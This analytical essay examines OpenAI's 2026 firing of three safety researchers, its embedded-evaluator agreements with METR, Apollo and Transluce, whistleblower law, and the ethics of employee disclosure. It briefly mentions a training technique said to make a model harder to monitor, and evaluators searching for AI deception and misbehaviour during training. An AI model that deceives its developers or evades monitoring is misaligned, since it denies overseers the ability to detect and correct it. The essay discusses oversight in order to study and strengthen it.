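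The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Each also posted an account of the reason OpenAI had given for the firing.

| Employee | Reason that OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
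|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still developing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from documents |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening the message within minutes |

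Balesni says he kept his managers informed, discussed the cross-company project with executives and board members, and understood that senior people supported it. Emails or meeting notes confirming this would be strong evidence that the project was part of his job. They would not prove that sharing each document was acceptable, since an executive can approve a project without approving every message.

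Wang's case has less to do with outside evaluators. If her account is right, OpenAI dismissed her over a mistake that its IT department had made possible and that she reported immediately. OpenAI says all three broke its rules more than once, so it may have had other complaints about her.

The three also denied being sources for a September article in *The Information*, a technology news site, about how OpenAI built its Astra model. The article said the technique might make the model harder to monitor. They argued they had no motive to leak this, because the article undermined their efforts to agree limits with other companies. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board that someone had shared, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

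### What OpenAI says about trust

In its first statement, OpenAI said that the employees had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but did not give details.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired the safety researchers after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the firings were about safety or speaking out and said its work depended on strong trust.

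OpenAI also shared an internal memo with reporters. In it, a research leader told staff that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers had recommended continuing to work with outside evaluators, keeping models' reasoning readable, and protecting open discussion between safety staff at OpenAI and elsewhere.

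The company's statements do not fully rule out Korbak's explanation. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work may have been part of the complaint. So Korbak could be right about what he heard in the meeting, even if the company had further reasons it did not tell him.

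An employer can have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, including other employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. Those reasons are weaker when the employee himself asks for the details. Korbak says the company did not tell him which messages were at fault and put nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns.

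OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still working out its rules for an investigation without precedent. Both could be right, because a company might have a clear rule against sending certain documents outside but none about what its contact may tell an investigator on the phone. Evidence that would help settle the matter includes the dates of the policies, any approval managers gave, and how OpenAI treated colleagues who sent METR similar material.

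If OpenAI's account is accurate, it removed people who had broken confidence, as almost any company would, but if the researchers are right, it punished them for ordinary cooperation with an evaluator it had invited in. Either way, safety staff kept their access only while their superiors trusted their judgment about handling information. Achiam had expected exclusion to start with product managers, but Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him this trust was gone and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

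### Why whistleblower law may not have covered them

SB 53 does not protect reports to an outside evaluator. If Korbak told METR something he was not allowed to share, the law did not protect him, even if the information concerned a catastrophic risk.

The three also raised concerns inside OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees because they worked on monitoring and alignment. If either had told a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the company's safety framework, and that report contributed to his dismissal, he could have a claim. The letter describes general openness about concerns, but no specific report of this kind, and it does not mention any whistleblower law.

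In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), updated in January, OpenAI keeps its earlier promise not to retaliate and expects managers to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly. But when Korbak answered an evaluator's question, he might have been explaining how a system worked or where to find a record rather than raising a concern. Laws and policies that protect complaints do not cover this routine cooperation, although outside testing depends on it.

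The firings show how a company can act when an employee's outside contacts have little protection, so they cannot show that stronger protection leads companies to exclude safety staff. A law that covered communication with approved evaluators might have made OpenAI more careful about dismissing Korbak, but also more reluctant to give him the job of talking to METR.

### Whether the firings frightened colleagues

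The three researchers wrote that the firings were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff could no longer tell what was allowed. They argued that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" can now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone has to guess. Wang wrote that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups might be fired next.

Their claim of a chilling effect is plausible, especially since staff knew that OpenAI had dismissed people whose work involved talking to outsiders and had not explained exactly what they did wrong. Surveys at the US nuclear regulator also suggest that news of a single case can spread widely. But the three no longer worked at OpenAI when they wrote the letter, and they had a personal interest in how people saw their dismissal. Comparing the number of messages between safety staff and evaluators before and after 1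 October would provide better evidence.

Fear of this kind could damage safety work even if no one is excluded from meetings. For example, when an evaluator asks for a log, the engineer who has it might send the request to a lawyer, and the evaluator might not get the log until three weeks later, after the launch decision. The engineer would have followed the rules, and a count of meeting invitations would not capture the delay.

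In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two other critics of the labs, Koch (2026) pointed to the timing of the firings. Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI fired the three. Koch concluded that a company under voluntary rules will share only what it wants to share.

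The timing of the dismissals is awkward for OpenAI but does not establish a motive, because a company about to open up to outsiders also has more reason to enforce its confidentiality rules. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded more narrowly that the public still hears only as much about safety incidents as the labs choose to reveal. That conclusion holds whichever side is right about the dismissals.

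On 31 October, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep a pause on the company's models in place until independent oversight existed. The letter put public pressure on OpenAI but, unlike a subpoena, could not force it to produce the messages that might settle the dispute.

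### New rules for outside evaluators

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its work from the inside.

METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. The agreement is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions in October. A company that wanted to be rid of METR would be unlikely to give it this job, but the public argument over the firings may have made it harder for OpenAI to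 drop METR.

The second fear was partly justified. OpenAI had shown before the firings that it wanted some control over assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) described principles from September that included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The November agreements add detailed limits on whom assessors may talk to and what they may repeat.

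Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has one of the larger projects. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees the team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

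An engineer who thinks a safety test is misleading cannot explain this to Apollo in private unless she is on the list. Even then, Apollo may publish what it learns from her only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

These rules could make some employees more candid. A product lead has less reason to guard his remarks if he knows they will not appear in a report without the company's agreement. In the economic models, similar commitments would let a tough reviewer still hear a great deal. But the rules also discourage employees from taking concerns about their own managers to the assessors, because the managers may find out. These employees could still use the company's anonymous hotline or go to the attorney general, but neither can examine a model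 as Apollo can.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a shorter project that started in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

- Its staff have six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to several models and their raw reasoning.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
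- OpenAI can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from the report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings, and Transluce can take disagreements to it.

Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Its right to report refusals is still valuable, because it would give outsiders a public list of what a reviewer asked to see and did not get, which they have lacked in every dispute over safety staff's access.

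Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees help evaluators find blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

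Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Mowshowitz agreed that the programme fell short of the promise but was glad to see it, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. The new programme gives outsiders more time inside the company than the summer's investigation, which the investigators described as brief.

Fear of leaks is one likely reason for the limits on conversations. Ordinary security is another, since the assessors may see source code and unreleased models. A new legal right to disclose is a much less likely reason, because SB 53 had been in force for over ten months by then and gives employees no right to take secrets to an evaluator.

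The November rules also do little to meet the researchers' last request, which was for OpenAI to set out how its employees may work with outside safety organisations in general. The rules cover only four assessors and their agreed projects. A researcher in Balesni's position, negotiating with several companies at once, would still need to know which documents he could share and who could approve them.

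### Employees who spoke in public and kept their jobs

In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, that called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. Wang had coined the term "pacing".

Only four people working at OpenAI at the time signed the 2024 letter on a right to warn, all anonymously. Nearly a hundred times as many signed the 2026 letter. SB 53 took effect between the two letters, but it is unlikely to explain much of the difference because it does not protect appeals to the public. July's accident probably explains more, and it is also easier to sign a petition when hundreds of colleagues have done so. The 2024 signatories also made a more threatening request, that companies tolerate some disclosure of confidential information.

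Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the petition supporting a slowdown, which makes it less likely that the company fired Wang merely for her views on pacing. But the petition came more than two months before the firings, so it cannot show whether staff still felt free to speak in October.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about where AI development was heading, and some people who still worked there publicly agreed. Employees who agree with a departing critic take a bigger risk than the critic, because they have to keep working with the people they have implicitly criticised. The Anthropic employees' willingness to agree publicly fits Askell's earlier account of colleagues there inviting her objections.

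None of this contradicts Achiam, who did not object to employees discussing risk as long as they kept confidential material to themselves. The petition and the statements at Anthropic expressed opinions about the industry. They show a product manager that a colleague is worried, but they don't show that the colleague will reveal what is said in a meeting. The people who spoke were also those who felt safest, and a count of signatures leaves out anyone who agreed but was afraid to sign.

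### Reorganisations as a rival explanation

Safety staff can lose influence through competition for resources, without any dispute over secrets. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

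OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in 2026. In February, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that the company had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other work. The team's leader, Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. OpenAI described the change as routine. That year it also merged safety with its research organisation, which it said would give safety a more direct role in launches.

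OpenAI's argument for the merger is plausible because researchers know about a new model long before a product team does, so safety staff who work with them can object while changes are still easy to make. But safety staff may then answer to a leader whose main job is to produce better models. They might object less even though they would know more, which is the same risk that friendly reviewers pose in the economic models. OpenAI could support its claim by publishing how early safety staff first tested each model released before and after the merger, and how often their findings changed a launch.

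The reorganisations also make it harder to measure the effect of whistleblower protection at OpenAI. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the company began moving safety staff to new teams within weeks. If an evaluator attended fewer launch meetings in March than in December, the reason could be that her colleagues had become wary of her new rights or that her old team no longer existed. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need meeting calendars from another developer that the law covers and that did not reorganise its safety teams that year.

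## What employees owe to internal decisions made in good faith

A safety reviewer who loses an argument about a launch usually owes the decision some deference, if the people who made it listened honestly and were open to changing their minds. She may keep arguing inside the company, but she should not make confidential information public just because she still disagrees. That duty no longer holds if the process was a sham, or if the danger is grave and she has strong evidence of it.

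Achiam worried about colleagues who would disclose whenever they felt morally obliged to. How often a conscientious reviewer would feel obliged depends on what she thinks she owes her company, her colleagues and the public. Philosophical arguments about these obligations can show what she could promise a wary product team without betraying the public, though they can't show whether product teams exclude safety staff.

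Suppose a company planned ten days of tests on whether a new model helps people make biological weapons, but managers stopped the tests after six. An evaluator told the launch panel that her team had not yet run the hardest ones. The panel heard her out, replied that the results so far were well below the danger threshold, and approved the launch. She still thinks the panel is wrong. She could accept the decision, resign, go to the authorities or give the test records to a journalist.

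### Arguing in the room and breaking confidence

The evaluator who objected did what Mowshowitz thinks morality requires. He argues that anyone in the room when a company is about to do something actively unsafe should try to stop it, whether or not safety is their job. He sets "a higher bar" for breaking confidentiality, and thinks almost everyone is too quick to do it.

It makes sense to treat internal objections differently from public disclosure because a panel can answer an objection, and an evaluator can withdraw it if she turns out to be wrong, but nobody can withdraw a document from the internet. A reviewer could therefore honestly tell a product lead that she will fight a bad launch as hard as she can but will almost never talk about it outside the company.

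The employee has also signed a confidentiality agreement, and the Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* counts a broken promise among the moral costs of disclosure. On the strictest view, a promise binds her even when breaking it would do good. Sanders (2013), in *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report (Digest Summary)*, discusses that view in connection with Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive who had promised to keep his company's secrets but spoke publicly about its cigarettes. Few people today would wish Wigand had stayed silent. A promise between two parties doesn't give them the right to hide a serious danger from a third.

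The promise still matters, mainly because colleagues rely on it. Suppose an engineer told the panel frankly that he too doubted one of the safeguards, because he expected his remark to stay private. If the evaluator publishes the minutes, she exposes someone who shared her concerns, and people at the next panel will say less. She should count that loss against disclosure, and its size depends on whether Achiam is right. If colleagues barely react to leaks, the loss is small, but if they react as he predicted, publishing may make several later launches more dangerous.

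However, frank discussion is only worth protecting if it affects decisions. If the panel approves everything, little is lost when people stop speaking openly to it.

A company also has a weaker claim on a promise it obtained through threats. Saunders points out in *Principles for the AGI Race* that under OpenAI's old exit agreements, the company could have fired a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then pressed them to sign away their freedom to tell the public or the government about the dispute. An employee is much less bound by a promise of that kind than by one she made freely on joining.

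### When twenty people can each disclose

The evaluator might also be wrong about the launch, or about whether publicity would help. So might anyone else who knows about the shortened tests. Suppose 20 employees know, disclosure would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

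Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, because the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts. In their model, everyone wants only the common good and nobody is biased. Each person estimates the value of the step with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step's harm is as large as a typical error, a single person would take it about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%.

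In a group where anyone can act alone, a rational member should ask what it would mean if she were the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious she should be if proposals are as likely to be good as bad and her estimates of their value are no more reliable than other members'. If only she can act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if her estimate exceeds 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the typical error. If four can act, the threshold rises to 1.

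The evaluator should therefore pause if 19 colleagues know what she knows and none of them wants to call a journalist. But if most of them agree with her and are silent because they fear losing their jobs, she would be wrong to treat their silence as disagreement. Protection against retaliation makes silence better evidence of what colleagues think, which makes deference more reasonable.

A company could reduce this risk by telling fewer people. If only five employees knew, the chance of a mistaken disclosure would fall from 64% to 23%. A manager could reasonably keep launch meetings small for this reason, without disliking safety staff. But a smaller group is also less likely to notice a real danger.

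### How a shared channel changes the odds

An internal channel can reduce mistaken disclosures without excluding anyone. Employees who use it may learn about a test they hadn't heard of, or find that several colleagues have already considered their argument. Suppose that, as a result, nine out of ten mistaken employees decide not to disclose. Each employee then has a 0.5% chance of wrongly going public, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does falls to about 10%.

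The channel's effect on employees who are right matters just as much. In the following example, which uses invented figures, disclosure is sometimes justified, and when it is, each employee acting alone has a 20% chance of going public.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone discloses when it would be a mistake | Chance that someone discloses when it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts alone | 64% | 99% |
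| The channel dissuades nine in ten, right or wrong | 10% | 33% |
| The channel dissuades nine in ten who are wrong and one in ten who are right | 10% | 98% |

A channel that merely wears employees down prevents as many mistakes as one that separates good concerns from bad ones, but it hides most real dangers, while the other hides very few. Leaks would fall in both cases, so counting them would not distinguish the two.

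These figures assume that employees judge independently, which is unrealistic when they read the same test reports. Suppose that in one case out of ten a misleading memo gives every employee a 50% chance of wrongly disclosing, and in the other nine nobody makes a mistake. Each employee still has a 5% chance of error overall, but the chance that at least one wrongly discloses falls from 64% to about 10%.

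Shared errors also make group decisions less reliable. If 20 people judge independently and each is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion votes. The misleading memo raises that rate to about 4%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a majority vote in some situations, but note that it corrects for bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. Members of a launch panel often own equity in the same company and face the same deadline. An evaluator who defers to them may replace her own random errors with their shared bias.

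### Whose judgment counts

Bostrom and colleagues would let people keep their own opinions, and their slogan for one form of deference is "comply in action, defy in thought". They suggest following existing laws and institutions if these prevent people from acting alone, but admit that this can mean deferring to a biased procedure.

The most serious objection Bostrom and colleagues consider is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the vote could include outsiders. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial.

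Including outsiders makes a large difference for AI. If the evaluator imagines a vote among the 20 employees, she will probably stay silent. If she imagines a vote among everyone a biological weapon could kill, the result is much less clear, although those voters would know less about the model than her colleagues. This is a good argument for giving a public official or an independent expert a say, but a weaker one for letting her decide on the public's behalf.

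The same arithmetic applies to launches. Suppose five companies could each release a model with a dangerous ability, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly believing the release is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is 67%. The managers who overruled the evaluator may work for the most optimistic of the five, in which case deferring to them does not reduce this risk.

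Giving every reviewer a veto can block many safe launches. If twenty reviewers each had a 5% chance of wrongly opposing a safe launch, and they erred independently, they would block 64% of safe launches. Safety staff therefore have good reason to accept a process in which they can be overruled.

### Whether the company is owed loyalty

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that whistleblowing combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation, and that each calls for a different kind of care. Dissenters should get their facts right, people who break with their own side should try other routes first, and accusers should be fair to the people they name.

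Fairness is the hardest of these obligations for the evaluator to meet. The panel members listened to her and gave a reason for their decision, but a headline about the company cutting its weapons tests short would make them look as if they were hiding something. If she went public, she would owe it to them to report their reason too.

Robert Larmer, a philosopher at the University of New Brunswick, considers whistleblowing entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a historical parallel in the subjects of corrupt kings, who distinguished loyalty to the institution of kingship from loyalty to a particular king. An evaluator could likewise be loyal to her company's stated mission of building safe AI while opposing managers who neglect it. But almost anyone who loses an argument can claim to understand the mission better than the people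 in charge, so this kind of loyalty does little to restrain her.

Ronald Duska went further and denied that employees owe companies any loyalty at all. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, summarises Duska's argument that loyalty is appropriate only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice with no expectation of reward, and that employment does not demand this. An evaluator whose employer would dismiss her in the next reorganisation may find that argument persuasive.

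Even if Duska is right, the employee loses only one of her reasons for restraint. She still made a promise that her colleagues relied on, and she may be mistaken. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, Duska also thought employees should normally use internal channels first unless the danger is immediate. His view therefore has more bearing on whom she has obligations to than on how she should act.

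### When disclosure is permitted or required

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson for engineers, lists five conditions:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that he will do nothing effective about it.
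3. She has exhausted the other internal procedures, or used as many as the danger and her own safety reasonably allow.
4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

In De George's scheme, the first three conditions make disclosure permissible, and all five together make it a duty. The evaluator has told the panel, but she could still go to the board. She can easily prove that the tests ended early, but she cannot yet show that the model will harm anyone, and doing so would probably require the tests that her managers cancelled.

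De George's test has a serious weakness when the wrong is a failure to test, because a company could keep its staff from ever meeting the first and fourth conditions by testing less. A better standard for such cases would be whether an impartial expert would consider the missing tests necessary, given how many people the model could harm. Since that standard requires less proof, it would make sense for employees to report to a more discreet recipient, such as a regulator who can order the tests without publishing anything.

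Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory conflicts with the facts about actual whistleblowers. They often suffer badly for speaking, some reveal wrongs that endanger nobody, and many speak too late to prevent the harm. Davis tested his alternative theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. His managers overruled him, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people aboard. Boisjoly then testified before a presidential commission. His testimony could not prevent those deaths, so De George's fifth condition, which requires good reason to believe that speaking out will prevent the harm, does not explain well why he should have testified, unless the harm in question is a future accident.

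Davis bases the duty on complicity, so an employee should disclose a serious wrong if she would otherwise contribute to it. This partly fits the evaluator, because her six days of results are part of the case for a launch she considers reckless. But she can reduce her part in it without going to the press, by insisting that the report list the missing tests, or by resigning if the company refuses.

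The best objection to Davis's view is that resigning may clear the evaluator's conscience while leaving the public in as much danger as before. His theory also gives no duty to an engineer on another team who learns about the same danger but did nothing to cause it, even if he is the only person with proof. It applies only if the company is doing something seriously wrong. If the panel made a reasonable judgment under uncertainty, there may be no wrong for the evaluator to be complicit in, even if the panel turns out to be mistaken.

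Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola treat reporting as part of an employee's ordinary role. Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power*, explains that they see an organisation as a set of connected roles, in which one person's wrongdoing threatens how the whole organisation works. Members should therefore hold each other to account so that the organisation can correct itself. This duty is close to what safety staff are already employed to do. It suggests that the evaluator should ask the panel to record its reasons and should then take the matter to the board's safety committee, much as American securities rules require companies' lawyers to do with evidence of serious violations.

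Jing objects that Ceva and Bocchiola's account relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well. If the board ignores the evaluator too, the account offers her less guidance, because she would be reporting to the people who caused the failure. It also requires much the same vigilance from a junior evaluator as from a vice president, who has far more power to correct the problem.

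### What engineers' codes require

Engineers have partly settled these conflicts by agreeing in advance that public safety comes first. The Institution of Structural Engineers, a professional body based in London, tells members in its guidance that they have an ethical responsibility to act if they witness a danger to others. If the concern is about their own employer, they should first raise it with their manager or another responsible person.

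The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose code is closer to AI work, accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary when leaders fail to act on a risk, but warns that misguided reports can themselves do harm.

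None of these rules makes the press the normal place to take a concern. They also let colleagues predict what an engineer will do. A manager who overrules an engineer on a matter of life and death knows that the engineer may have to inform an authority, and can't reasonably treat that as a personal betrayal. AI evaluators have no comparable code binding all of them, so a product lead has to guess what each reviewer will feel obliged to do. A shared code with a narrow duty to report could make safety staff easier to trust, though a broad duty might scare people off, as the therapists' duty to protect apparently did with some patients.

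### What makes a process deserve deference

An employee has little reason to defer to a procedure that could not have changed the outcome. Five features matter most:

- The process hears the concern while there is still time to act on it.
- Some of the people who decide have no stake in the launch.
- They give reasons that address the concern.
- The employee can appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.
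- Someone in the process can stop the launch, and would do so if the evidence were strong enough.

Reasons are important because they can change the evaluator's mind. If the panel tells her that another team ran equivalent tests last week, that may remove her concern, but hearing only that leadership is comfortable with the risk gives her no information about the model.

Independence is hard to achieve. Saunders argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people without conflicts of interest should be involved in any decision that risks disaster, and that independent reviewers should check the case for going ahead. He also doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. That doubt applies to safety staff as well as executives. An evaluator who designed the tests may overestimate what four more days of testing would reveal,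 and an engineer who built the safeguards may overestimate how well they work.

Saunders recommends sending anonymous reports to every board member, any relevant regulator and an outside technical body at the same time. As an example of a bad channel, he describes a phone line to a single director who can identify the caller and has a reason to keep embarrassing matters quiet. The outside body would protect confidential details, but could state publicly that it had received several concerns and thought the company was acting irresponsibly on a particular issue. This would warn the public without making an individual employee decide which secrets to reveal. The arrangement would particularly help the evaluator, whose concern is easy to describe without explaining how the model works.

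Internal argument can work even in a process that lacks some of these features. According to Saunders, the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew posed a critical risk. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether the company might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models, and OpenAI promised to withhold models at the two highest risk levels unless it could reduce the risk.

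He remained uncomfortable that the chief executive could override the advisory group, and later resigned. Many or all of the people who had spoken up in that discussion also left. Their departures don't prove that the company punished them, but employees have much less reason to defer to a process if the people who make it work keep leaving.

Saunders lists signs that an employee can no longer uphold her principles inside a company, such as managers keeping important information from her, isolating her from power or never seriously considering alternatives. He thinks the safest default is then to leave. Leaving protects her from being drawn further into bad decisions, but the company also loses a critic. If she is an evaluator whose objections sometimes delay a dangerous launch, she may do more good by staying than by resigning, as long as she can still see what is going on.

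### How the evaluator should decide

Suppose the company had not publicly promised ten days of tests, the panel included someone with no stake in the launch, and the company agreed to run the remaining tests the following week and withdraw the model if they went badly. The evaluator should then accept the decision and keep pressing for the tests. The company can take a model offline if the model runs only on company servers. If the company were about to publish the model for anyone to download, nobody could undo the release, and she would have a much stronger reason to appeal to the board before it happened.

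If the company's published safety framework did promise ten days, the managers were breaking a commitment to the public as well as rejecting her advice. Hearing her politely did not give them the right to waive that commitment. After raising the breach internally, she could report it to California's attorney general, who can investigate without publishing the model's secrets. State law would protect her if she is a covered employee.

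The process would also have failed if her only reply came within the hour from the executive responsible for the launch date, who had not read her results. She would then owe the decision little deference, but her promise to her colleagues would still count. She should go to the board or the authorities before considering the press, and leave colleagues' private remarks out of what she discloses unless they are essential.

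The case for going public is strongest if the model gave a tester effective help with a biological weapon on the sixth day, the managers stopped the tests because of it, and the authorities did not act in time. Even then, the employee should reveal that the company found a dangerous ability and launched the model anyway, but not the instructions the model gave.

The evaluator could do all this carefully and still be wrong, perhaps because the instructions would not have worked. Mowshowitz thinks any sensible version of the letter's fourth principle would come with the warning "you had better be right". That warning would discourage reckless disclosures, but it would also deter an evaluator who is 80% sure of a danger that could kill thousands of people. It would be better to judge her by whether her belief was reasonable and whether she revealed more than she needed to. She can know both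 before she speaks, and a product lead can reasonably ask her to meet both standards.
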